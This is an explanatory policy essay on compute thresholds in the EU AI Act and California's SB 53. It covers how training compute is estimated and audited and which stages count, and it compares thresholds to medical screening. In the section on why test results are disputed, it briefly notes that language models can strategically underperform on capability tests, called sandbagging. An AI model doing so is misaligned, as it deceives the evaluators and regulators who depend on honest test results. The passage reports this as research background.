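Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate the total training compute, including later stages, before it starts the large pre-training run, which may follow smaller experimental runs. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must give the figure and explain how it arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, the provider should closely monitor its actual and expected compute throughout training and the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

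The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30 per cent. For a model near the cutoff, that margin can leave doubt about which side the model falls on. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 could mean a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, and an estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 could mean 9.8 × 10^24. A provider that plans to use 5 × 10^25 is above the cutoff even with a 30 per cent error. Early estimates therefore work best for the largest models, which lawmakers most wanted to find.

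### Compute added after the first plan

Estimates made before training were most reliable when pre-training used nearly all the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind in 2025, puts pre-training's share at 90 to 99 per cent when the EU drafted the AI Act. By 2025, the compute used for reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that improves a model's problem-solving, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and the article warned that it could soon make up most of the total. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took about one-fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding that proportion would put any pre-training run above about 8.3 × 10^25 operations over the American cutoff.

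The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate in advance. In pre-training, the developer fixes the amount of data and can apply the formula. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, and the developer may keep going for as long as the results improve. Generating a token takes one forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter, but the developer may discard most of what the model produces. If a model generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. The estimate therefore depends on the share of answers the developer keeps, which it may not know until it sees them.

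A model can also cross the threshold in small steps. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and then improves it every few months with another 8 × 10^23. The total is 8.8 × 10^24 after one update, 9.6 × 10^24 after two, and 1.04 × 10^25 after three, which is over the threshold. The Commission treats all these versions as one model, so the provider has to notify the Commission when planning the third update. California's definition likewise adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. Under either rule, the warning still comes late. By the third update, the model may have been in use for a year without the security and evaluations required above the threshold, and if the provider published the parameters, other people will already have copies.

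## How the figure is checked and why it is hard to dispute

A developer calculates its own operation count and has a reason to prefer a low one, since a model just below the cutoff escapes the extra duties. The threshold therefore needs a figure that others can check. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes between companies that report too low a figure and companies that fail to report a training run at all. A regulator can check a reported figure fairly easily, but finding an unreported run is much harder.

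### Checking a reported figure

A provider that notifies the Commission must give its compute estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25. Providers of general-purpose models below the cutoff, apart from exempt open-source ones, must still record training compute, training time and energy use in their technical documentation. The Commission can request this documentation, so it can check the figures of companies that say they are just under the cutoff.

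A regulator can start with the developer's logs, which hold the inputs to the hardware estimate, then repeat that estimate and compare it with the one based on the model's size and data. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a company has broken the rules. That seems too generous, because the European and American cutoffs themselves differ by a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues would also let the regulator ask for the inputs behind each estimate, which is more useful for smaller gaps.

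Suppose a company documents 9 × 10^24 operations for a model, calculated from the model's size and training data. According to its logs, 8,000 H100 chips ran for 60 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, or about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. There may be an innocent explanation, since the logs cover everything the chips did, including tests and failed experiments that the company does not have to count. But the company has to explain the difference of about 7 × 10^24 operations, which it should be able to do from its records of which jobs ran on which days.

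The logs have some technical limits. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the regulator has to know which format the developer used. If two jobs share a chip, the utilisation figure does not separate them. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip.

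A company can hand over these logs without showing how its model works, because chip numbers, hours and utilisation reveal little about the architecture or the data. The other method requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, which many developers regard as trade secrets, so Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, although they would have companies report both results and use an average of the two. Neither method would detect a company that falsified all its records consistently, so a regulator also needs records from another party.

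### Cloud records and chip counts

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which keep records of chip types, hours and network connections for billing. Heim and Koessler consider this an advantage of training compute, because a cloud company can verify how much a customer used without seeing the model's architecture or training data.

An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour on 16-bit numbers, or twice that on 8-bit numbers. A customer that rented a total of one million chip-hours cannot have used more than about 7 × 10^24 operations on those chips, so the bill would be enough to rule out that it crossed the European cutoff. The company with 8,000 chips would be billed for 11.5 million chip-hours, which allows up to 4.1 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. The regulator could tell from the bill that the company could have crossed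 the cutoff, but would need the utilisation figure to determine whether it did.

A cloud company can also tell with some confidence whether a customer was training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using signals such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Training runs that a customer deliberately hides are harder to detect, and nobody has systematically tested the software on them.

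The main obstacles are legal and commercial. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission authority over cloud data, and about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. As a first step, they suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. These records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside supplier to ask.

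Chip counts can help regulators find training runs that nobody has reported. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, which corresponds to about 101,000 H100s. Regulators can also use public announcements, and could require chip makers to disclose large sales. In 2024 Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If it ran all of them on one model for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 10^27 operations, ten times the American cutoff. But a company can also use its chips to answer users' questions or split them among many projects, so regulators can use chip counts to decide which companies to ask, but can learn little from them about what those companies trained.

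Electricity use has the same weakness. A long training run draws a lot of power at a steady rate, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

### What is feasible in 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based oversight methods by how ready they are for use. Regulators could already use cloud records, software that detects AI training in those records, rough power monitoring and data centre inspections. Inspections take a lot of staff time and cannot be continuous, but they need no new technology.

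The methods that would give the strongest assurance need more research. One is a tamper-resistant counter built into the chip. The H100 already counts operations, but engineers designed its counters for finding faults and software can access them, so a regulator could rely on them only if the chip's owner cooperated. Tamper-resistant versions would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Another method would have developers save copies of the parameters at intervals during training, so that an inspector could repeat parts of the run and check that the results match. No efficient, provably secure version of this method exists yet.

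Governments have made little use of the available checks. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical check. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend two low-cost supplements. The first is a safe way for employees to report violations, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them. The second is for regulators to look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would only be a reason to ask questions, because better training methods would produce the same pattern.

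### Why test results are easier to dispute

Capability evaluations are a more direct guide to danger than an operation count, but their results depend on choices that honest testers can make differently. Erben and colleagues note that scores change with the wording of the question, the context provided and how the tester gets the model to reason.

Capability test scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. In one study, a model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 45 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. After additional training on high-quality synthetic data, using only about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training, it solved 68 per cent. If a law set its threshold at 60 per cent, the model would fall above or below it depending on whether the tester had done this training, even though the training would barely change the model's operation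 count.

Heim and Koessler say that a thorough evaluation should use such techniques to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. But when a model fails at a dangerous task, the company and the regulator may disagree about whether the model lacks the ability or the company did not try hard enough to bring it out, and neither can easily prove the other wrong.

A model may also do worse in a test than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can cause this through training or prompting, and language models can also underperform strategically. The version a company submits for testing may differ from the one it releases. An operation count does not have these problems, because a finished model's behavior in a test cannot change how much arithmetic its training took.

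Disagreements about the count also matter less because the relevant differences in compute are so large. If one estimate of a model's training compute is 2 × 10^25 and another is 4 × 10^25, both are above the European cutoff and below the American one, so the model's legal status is the same under either estimate. Since training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, a twofold error equals about five or six months of growth.

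On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase, a factor of 1.4 covers about 15 per cent of a step. If models were spread evenly on this scale between 10^24 and 10^27, only about one in ten would be within a factor of 1.4 of the European cutoff. The usual gap between the two estimation methods would not change the classification of the other nine.

The operation count has these advantages because it measures something narrower than risk. A regulator and a company can agree on a model's count and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Most disputes about the count itself are over which operations to include.

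### Which operations count

The main dispute is over whether to count compute used in training after pre-training. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because they think a new count for every fine-tuned version would force companies to keep re-evaluating their models and bring many more companies under the law. They would instead set the cutoff to allow for later improvements, and repeat capability evaluations periodically and for each new family of models.

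Figures from around 2024 support the view that later training added little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI further trained its version of Llama, Tülu 405B, to prefer better answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

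The Commission counts later training because it also adds to what a model can do. Under its guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something.

The case for this broader count has grown stronger as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning. An extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training on the finished moves would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was far too specialised for these laws to cover, but reasoning training for chatbots works in a similar way.

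Erben and colleagues would count an operation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This includes reinforcement learning. Heim co-authored both works, which differ on this point, but according to the later study, its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

The table applies the three approaches to an invented model.

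| Stage | Operations | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's own attempts | 2.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data for reuse | 1.5 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
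| **Total** | 12.5 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 10.5 × 10^24 |

Only the Commission's total is above 10^25. All three totals come from the same logs, and better measurement would not settle which is right.

Counting only pre-training was reasonable when everything else added a few per cent, but it is hard to defend now that reinforcement learning can use a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or more. The practical objection still matters for companies that adapt other people's models. The EU's one-third rule for modified models largely answers it, but California's law has no similar rule.

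### Synthetic data and models built on other models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the data is private, the Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including those for examples that the developer threw away. It excludes publicly accessible data, because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, since such data works much like a collection of human writing. An auditor often cannot tell whether a model wrote a set of texts, or which model did. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital on training compute mentions synthetic data generation, so the Commission's reading is closer to the text. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, which leaves its treatment open.

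Under the Commission's rule, two companies that use the same data can have different compute totals. If one generates the data privately and the other downloads it after publication, only the first has to count the compute used to generate it. A company that buys a private data set may also have to count that compute, even if it has no way of knowing how much was used.

Distilled models raise a similar problem. The Commission does not count the operations used to train the larger model behind them. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may need to count those operations, because a distilled model can rival the larger one after far less training. Doing so would avoid a gap in the law, but a small model's figure would then include the larger model's whole total, which may be secret.

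Combining models can change the total even more. Suppose a developer builds one large model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 operations. The Commission would add up the compute used to train all the combined parameters, for a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10^25, because they expect the combination mostly to bring together abilities the ten models already had. They accept that regulators may have to reconsider this rule if developers exploit it.

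Open models cause the most problems under California's rule. Suppose an open model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and a retailer fine-tunes it with another 10^22. In the EU, the retailer would have to add more than 4 × 10^25 operations to become the provider of the modified model. California adds later training to the original run, so the retailer's version is above the cutoff and, on a literal reading, the retailer is a frontier developer.

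Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, but it might not be able to tell whether it had, because Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute. He proposes keeping the cumulative compute count and limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development. This would exclude Airbnb while still covering firms that build advanced AI products on open models.

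Under the Commission's fallback, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses the legal cutoff instead. It then becomes the provider if it adds more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to a systemic-risk model, or about 3.3 × 10^22 to any other general-purpose model.

### What outsiders can find out

A regulator that can demand documents needs only a few numbers and a short calculation to check a compute figure. Checking is much harder for outsiders because most developers keep those numbers private. Erben and colleagues found that, among leading developers, only DeepSeek had published much about how it trained its reasoning models or divided its compute.

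Suppose an outsider knows that a developer has a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI's Memphis cluster reached in 2024. Large training runs usually last two to four months, at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation. If the developer used the whole cluster with 16-bit arithmetic, the total could be from 1.0 × 10^26 to 6.2 × 10^26 operations. If it may have used only a quarter of the chips, the lower figure drops to 2.6 × 10^25. The highest estimate is then 24 times the lowest, and the American cutoff lies between them.

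The public therefore cannot easily tell which models a law covers, or even how many. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007. The state of California cannot tell much more easily, because the transparency reports that SB 53 requires do not have to include an operation count.

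## Compute thresholds in the terms of medical screening

A regulator can know a model's operation count exactly and still not know how well such counts identify dangerous models. Doctors face the same problem when they screen large numbers of apparently healthy people with a quick test, because the test misses some cases of disease and flags some people who don't have it. They have developed measures of both kinds of error and a list of conditions that a screening programme should meet before it starts.

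Writers on compute thresholds have mostly compared them to things other than medical screening. Heim and Koessler compared them to rules on contaminants, online platforms and personal data. *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, compares compute to a car's horsepower, since a lighter or better engineered car can be faster with less horsepower. No author appears to have worked through the comparison with medical screening, so the application to AI below is original, and its numbers of dangerous and harmless models are invented.

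### Screening and diagnosis

The standard work on medical screening is *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a monograph for the World Health Organization. It adopts a definition from a 1951 American conference, under which screening uses rapid tests to sort apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. People who test positive have to see a doctor for a diagnosis, because screening does not provide one.

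England's bowel cancer programme works this way. According to NHS England's *Your guide to NHS bowel cancer screening*, people aged 54 to 74 receive a home kit, the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), every two years. They post a small stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it, because bowel cancers and polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, sometimes bleed. About 97 or 98 people in 100 need no further tests. The other two or three have blood at or above a set level, and the NHS offers them an appointment to discuss a colonoscopy, an examination of the inside of the bowel. Blood in the stool has several possible causes, so a positive result is only a reason to investigate further. In rare cases a colonoscopy damages the bowel, which is one reason to choose carefully who has one.

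Most people who have a colonoscopy after a positive bowel screening test do not have cancer. Public Health Scotland's *Scottish bowel screening programme statistics* report that 34,676 people invited from May 2023 to April 2025, or 2.8 per cent of those tested, had a positive result. About three-quarters of them had a colonoscopy, and doctors found cancer in 1,295, or 5.0 per cent of those examined. Nearly two-thirds of these cancers were at the two earliest stages, when treatment is most likely to work.

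### How to measure a screening test

To find out how accurate a screening test is, researchers compare its results with those of a thorough examination, called the reference test, in the same people. Each person then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the disease and test positive, and false negatives (FN) have it and test negative. False positives (FP) are healthy and test positive, and true negatives (TN) are healthy and test negative. Five measures follow from these counts:

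- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the disease whom the test flags
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy people whom the test clears
- positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the disease
- negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of cleared people who are healthy
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / everyone tested, the share of all people who have the disease.

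*Multi-Target Stool DNA and the Fecal Immunochemical Test* (2025), a review of 55 studies, found that FIT had a sensitivity of 71.6 per cent for bowel cancer and a specificity of 96.3 per cent, with colonoscopy as the reference test. By that estimate, FIT misses more than a quarter of cancers. Estimates vary even for this common test. In *Novel Technologies for Gastrointestinal Cancer Detection*, Barlow, Bailey and colleagues (2026) combined four studies that used the same cutoff and got a sensitivity of 87 per cent, with a plausible range of 56 to 97 per cent.

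A patient with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, which also depends on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Suppose that 300 people out of 100,000 have bowel cancer. A test with the review's sensitivity and specificity flags about 215 of them, along with about 3,690 of the 99,700 people without it. Only 5.5 per cent of the people it flags have cancer, which is close to the Scottish figure. The test is fairly accurate, but so few people have cancer that a small error rate among healthy people produces far more false positives than true positives.

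Programme managers can reduce false positives by raising a test's cutoff, but the test then misses more cancers. Harlass, Knudsen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical testing*, estimated that for men in their sixties, a cutoff of 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool gives a sensitivity of 83.2 per cent and a specificity of 88.0 per cent. At 50 micrograms, sensitivity drops to 61.7 per cent and specificity rises to 97.0 per cent. Lawmakers face the same trade-off when they choose between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

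### A hypothetical population of 1,000 models

Suppose developers have trained 1,000 general-purpose models, and a thorough examination of them all would find 10 that are dangerous, meaning able to contribute materially to large-scale harm. A compute threshold flags 30 of the models, and 8 of those are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 8 | 22 | 30 |
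| Below the cutoff | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The prevalence is 1 per cent, and the other measures are:

sensitivity = 8 / 10 = 80%

specificity = 968 / 990 ≈ 97.8%

positive predictive value = 8 / 30 ≈ 27%

negative predictive value = 968 / 970 ≈ 99.8%

The threshold can work as a screening test even though it is wrong about nearly three-quarters of the models it flags. A regulator that examines the 30 flagged models finds a dangerous one in roughly every four examinations, whereas a regulator that picked models at random would need about a hundred examinations to find one. Scottish doctors carry out 20 colonoscopies for each cancer they find, and the programme is considered a success. Wilson and Jungner regard a fairly high rate of false positives as acceptable in screening.

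The argument holds only if the follow-up does little harm to those who did not need it. Wilson and Jungner warn that large numbers of fruitless referrals can harm the people referred and turn the public and the medical profession against screening. Among the European duties, expensive security and the public label of "systemic risk" come closest to such harm. Many false alarms in bowel screening also bring a more direct benefit than examining a harmless model does. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *FIT Screening Participation Stabilizes After Initial Round, Meta-Analysis Finds*, between 44.6 and 48.7 per cent of people with a positive FIT have adenomas, a type of polyp that doctors can remove before it becomes cancer.

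The negative predictive value is more misleading. It is as high as 99.8 per cent mainly because dangerous models are rare in the example. A threshold so high that it flagged no models would still have a negative predictive value of 99.0 per cent, although it would miss every dangerous one. The two missed models are only 0.2 per cent of those below the cutoff, but they are a fifth of all the dangerous models, and nobody is examining them.

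Specificity and negative predictive value also depend on which models a regulator counts. If the example included another 9,000 small, harmless models, all below the cutoff, specificity would rise to 99.8 per cent and negative predictive value to 99.98 per cent, although the threshold would be no better at identifying dangerous models. Sensitivity and positive predictive value would stay at 80 and 27 per cent, so a defender of the threshold should have to report those two figures.

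Positive predictive value would rise if dangerous models became more common. With the same sensitivity and specificity but 100 dangerous models in 1,000, the threshold would flag 80 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value would be 80 per cent. With one dangerous model in 1,000, it would be under 4 per cent. Wilson and Jungner mention the extreme case of parasitic worms in places where almost everybody has them. Doctors there may do better to treat everyone without screening. By the same reasoning, if nearly every general-purpose model became dangerous, lawmakers would do better to regulate them all without a filter.

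### Where the comparison breaks down

The figures in the example assume an examination that would settle which models are dangerous, and regulators don't have one. Colonoscopy is also imperfect, and Harlass and colleagues assume that it detects 95 per cent of cancers and 75 per cent of the smallest adenomas. But doctors agree on what a bowel cancer is and how to look for one. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of capability evaluations. According to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, these tests may on their own miss how people will use a system after its release. The risk also depends on attackers and on society's defences, so a model could become more or less dangerous without changing.

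Evaluators also make mistakes. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a mathematical model of such tests, defines "test sensitivity" as the rate at which evaluators detect that a system has reached a given level of danger. Evaluators need high sensitivity at every level worth testing for to have a good chance of judging a system correctly. If they missed two of the eight dangerous models above the cutoff in the example, they would count only six among the 30 and calculate the threshold's positive predictive value as 20 per cent instead of 27.

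Danger is also a matter of degree. Wilson and Jungner describe a similar difficulty with blood pressure and blood sugar, which vary continuously across a population, with no gap between the well and the ill. In one survey, about 16 per cent of adults had diabetes by the blood-sugar level that doctors commonly used, and Wilson and Jungner doubted that so many people needed treatment. They note that if everyone above a chosen level counts as ill by definition, the test can have no false positives at that level, and sensitivity and specificity lose their theoretical meaning. Abilities such as giving useful advice on making a weapon probably vary continuously too. The number of dangerous models would then depend on where somebody drew the line, so a regulator would have to define "dangerous" independently of compute before calculating any of the five measures.

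#### Misses that nobody counts

Even with an agreed examination, a regulator could estimate the threshold's sensitivity only if it examined models on both sides of the cutoff. When researchers check mostly the people who tested positive, they overlook many of the misses, an error statisticians call verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan appears to have caught 50 cancers out of 55, a sensitivity of 91 per cent. But only a tenth of the patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so there are probably about 50 cancers in that group. The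 same correction gives about 67 cancers in the abnormal group, so sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 per cent.

The correction is unreliable when researchers observe only a few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77 per cent. With one cancer it would have been 87 per cent, a difference of ten points from a single patient's result.

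A regulator would be in a worse position with the 1,000 models. The threshold's true sensitivity is 80 per cent, because it flags eight of the ten dangerous models. A regulator that examined only the 30 models above the cutoff would find those eight and estimate the sensitivity at 100 per cent. If it also examined 40 models chosen at random from the 970 below, it would have a 92 per cent chance of finding neither of the two dangerous ones, and its estimate would not change. If it happened to find one, it would calculate that about 24 dangerous models had been missed and that sensitivity was only 25 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two, it would have to examine about 750 of the 970, which would make the filter of little use.

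Medicine can count the cancers that screening misses because most eventually cause symptoms and patients go to a doctor. Public Health Scotland can report that screening finds only about a third of bowel cancers in the eligible population, partly because a third of those invited never return the kit. A dangerous model below the compute threshold might never cause an incident, or might help with one that nobody traces to it. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but neither the AI Act nor the state laws require anyone to look for such models systematically. Regulators will therefore learn of misses mainly through outside researchers or accidents.

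#### A small population that keeps changing

The review of FIT drew on 55 studies, but AI regulators have a few models to learn from, and perhaps very few dangerous ones. In the example, which has ten dangerous models, one more miss would reduce the threshold's sensitivity from 80 to 70 per cent.

Knowledge about a medical test also stays accurate much longer than knowledge about a compute threshold. Doctors can expect bowel cancers next year to bleed about as much as those they studied last year, but leading AI models use several times more compute each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. With that many models above the threshold, a flag will mean something different from what it means now.

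The relation between compute and ability also changes. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for o1-high, an OpenAI model, probably took less than 10 per cent as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, and argued that each operation used for reasoning training adds far more ability than one used for pre-training. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ widely in ability. Transformer proposed a cutoff just above the compute of GPT-4, because people knew that GPT-4 could not design biological weapons. That was a sensible use of the evidence at the time, but the evidence showed only that one model with that much compute was harmless. A later model with better training methods could be more dangerous with the same compute.

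#### Developers who can respond to the rule

Unlike a tumour, a company can change its behaviour in response to screening. Heim and Koessler think the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker and therefore safer model. They accept that better methods will let developers do more with less compute, but they call this natural progress rather than evasion. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a critical essay from Hyperdimensional, argues in effect that the motive does not matter, since compute costs money and developers have reason to use less of it even without a law. For screening purposes the essay is right, because a dangerous model below the cutoff is a false negative whether its developer was trying to avoid the law or save money.

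Developers can stay below the cutoff without better pre-training. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including reusing parts of existing models and using an unusually large amount of computation when the finished model answers a question. None of the rules the paper reviewed attaches a duty to the computation used to answer questions.

#### The harm from one miss

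When FIT misses a cancer, the harm falls on one person, who is told to see a doctor about any symptoms and receives another kit two years later. A missed model could harm many people, and nobody can withdraw it if its developer has published the parameters. The closer medical parallel is screening for an infectious disease such as tuberculosis, where an undetected case can infect others. Wilson and Jungner ask for a very low rate of false negatives in all screening, partly because infection can spread. By that standard, a threshold that misses one dangerous model in five is a poor test. The bowel programme tolerates a higher share of misses partly because it repeats the test, so a cancer that did not bleed in one round may be found in the next.

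### The conditions for a worthwhile programme

Wilson and Jungner list ten principles for deciding whether to screen apparently healthy people for a disease. The table applies them to compute thresholds, replacing the disease with harm from a model, diagnosis with evaluation, and treatment with safeguards.

| Condition for screening | Compute thresholds | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is an important problem | Large-scale harm would be grave even if dangerous models are rare | Yes |
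| Doctors have an accepted treatment | Safeguards exist, but they are imperfect | Partly |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Thorough evaluation needs scarce specialists | Partly |
| The disease has a recognisable early stage | Developers can examine a model before release | Yes |
| A suitable test exists | The count is cheap and quick, but its sensitivity is unknown | Partly |
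| People accept the test | Several legislatures have adopted it, against opposition | Mostly |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | The path from compute to harm is poorly understood and changing | No |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Companies set many of their own capability thresholds | No |
| The cost is in proportion to other spending on health | Nobody has measured the benefit | Unknown |
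| Screening continues over time | Laws provide for reviews of the cutoff | Mostly |

A rare disease can meet the first condition. Wilson and Jungner's example is phenylketonuria, an extremely uncommon inherited disorder that justifies screening because its consequences are very serious if doctors do not treat it early in life. A defender of compute thresholds can make the same argument about models that could help cause mass casualties.

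Wilson and Jungner consider treatment perhaps the most important condition for screening, because finding a disease early doesn't help if doctors can't change its course. They doubted the value of mass X-rays for lung cancer, since patients whose tumours were found early lived little longer than the rest. A developer that finds a dangerous ability can delay release, restrict access or train the model to refuse certain requests. These measures help, but people find ways around refusals, and a developer can't enforce any of the measures once it has released an open model. Early detection is therefore useful only if the developer examines the model before release.

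Even well-established screening programmes are short of facilities. Only 41.5 per cent of Scottish patients had their colonoscopy within four weeks of a positive result, and 18.6 per cent waited more than eight weeks. When the NHS lowered its FIT cutoff, it had to plan for 35 per cent more screening colonoscopies a year, according to UKRI's *Bowel cancer screening saving thousands of lives each year*. If regulators had to examine the hundreds of models that Kumar and Manning forecast, they would need far more evaluators or have to rely on the developers' own tests.

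Compute is an indirect index of danger, and Wilson and Jungner warn that indirect indices tend to produce more errors. At the time, doctors screened for glaucoma by measuring pressure inside the eye, which was easy to do. One survey then found as many glaucoma patients with normal pressure as with raised pressure, so a screen based on pressure alone would have missed half of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Governor Newsom's expert group, accepts that a useful threshold must be a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what people can measure. The glaucoma case shows that such a compromise can miss many cases without anyone noticing until it is checked.

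Whether people accept a compute threshold depends mostly on what happens to models that exceed it. SecurityWeek reported that in 2024 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 operations. An examination alone would not prevent anyone from training that model.

Doctors can calculate whether screening is worth the money when they know how the disease develops. Harlass and colleagues simulated polyps turning into cancers over a lifetime and estimated that yearly FIT screening of 1,000 women from the age of 45 would prevent 23 to 26 deaths and require about 1,800 to 1,900 extra colonoscopies. Across their two simulations, the estimated net cost per woman ranged from a saving of $606 to an expense of $504. AI regulators cannot make a comparable estimate, because nobody knows how often a model of a given size would lead to a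 disaster or how many disasters an examination would prevent.

Without an agreed policy on whom to treat, two developers that get the same evaluation result may take different precautions. California leaves large developers to set their own criteria. Wilson and Jungner describe similar confusion when screening programmes refer borderline patients to doctors who had no part in setting the criteria. Some of these patients go untreated, and others receive long-term treatment they may not need.

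Screening also has to continue, partly because results change from one round to the next. As programmes repeated FIT in the same populations, the share of positive results that turned out to be cancer fell from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent, probably because the first rounds had already found many of the existing cancers. Regulators can't expect the same decline with compute thresholds, because new models replace the old ones. The NHS routinely offers another test to people with a clear result. The AI Act and California's SB 53 provide for reviews of the cutoff, but not for routine retesting of models below it. Such a model is examined again only if further training takes it over the cutoff or somebody reports a concern.

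## Dangerous models that fall below the threshold

Nobody has measured what share of dangerous models a compute threshold flags, but since 2024 the indirect evidence has shifted against defenders of these thresholds. The filter depends on the links between compute and prediction error, between error and ability, and between ability and harm. When developers learn to get more ability from the same compute, a dangerous model can more easily stay below a fixed cutoff.

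### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known version of this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Scaling laws predict a model's error in pre-training, but not which abilities will appear at which size. Cleaner data, fine-tuning and access to tools also greatly improve a model with very little compute. Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and would likely fail to reduce risk.

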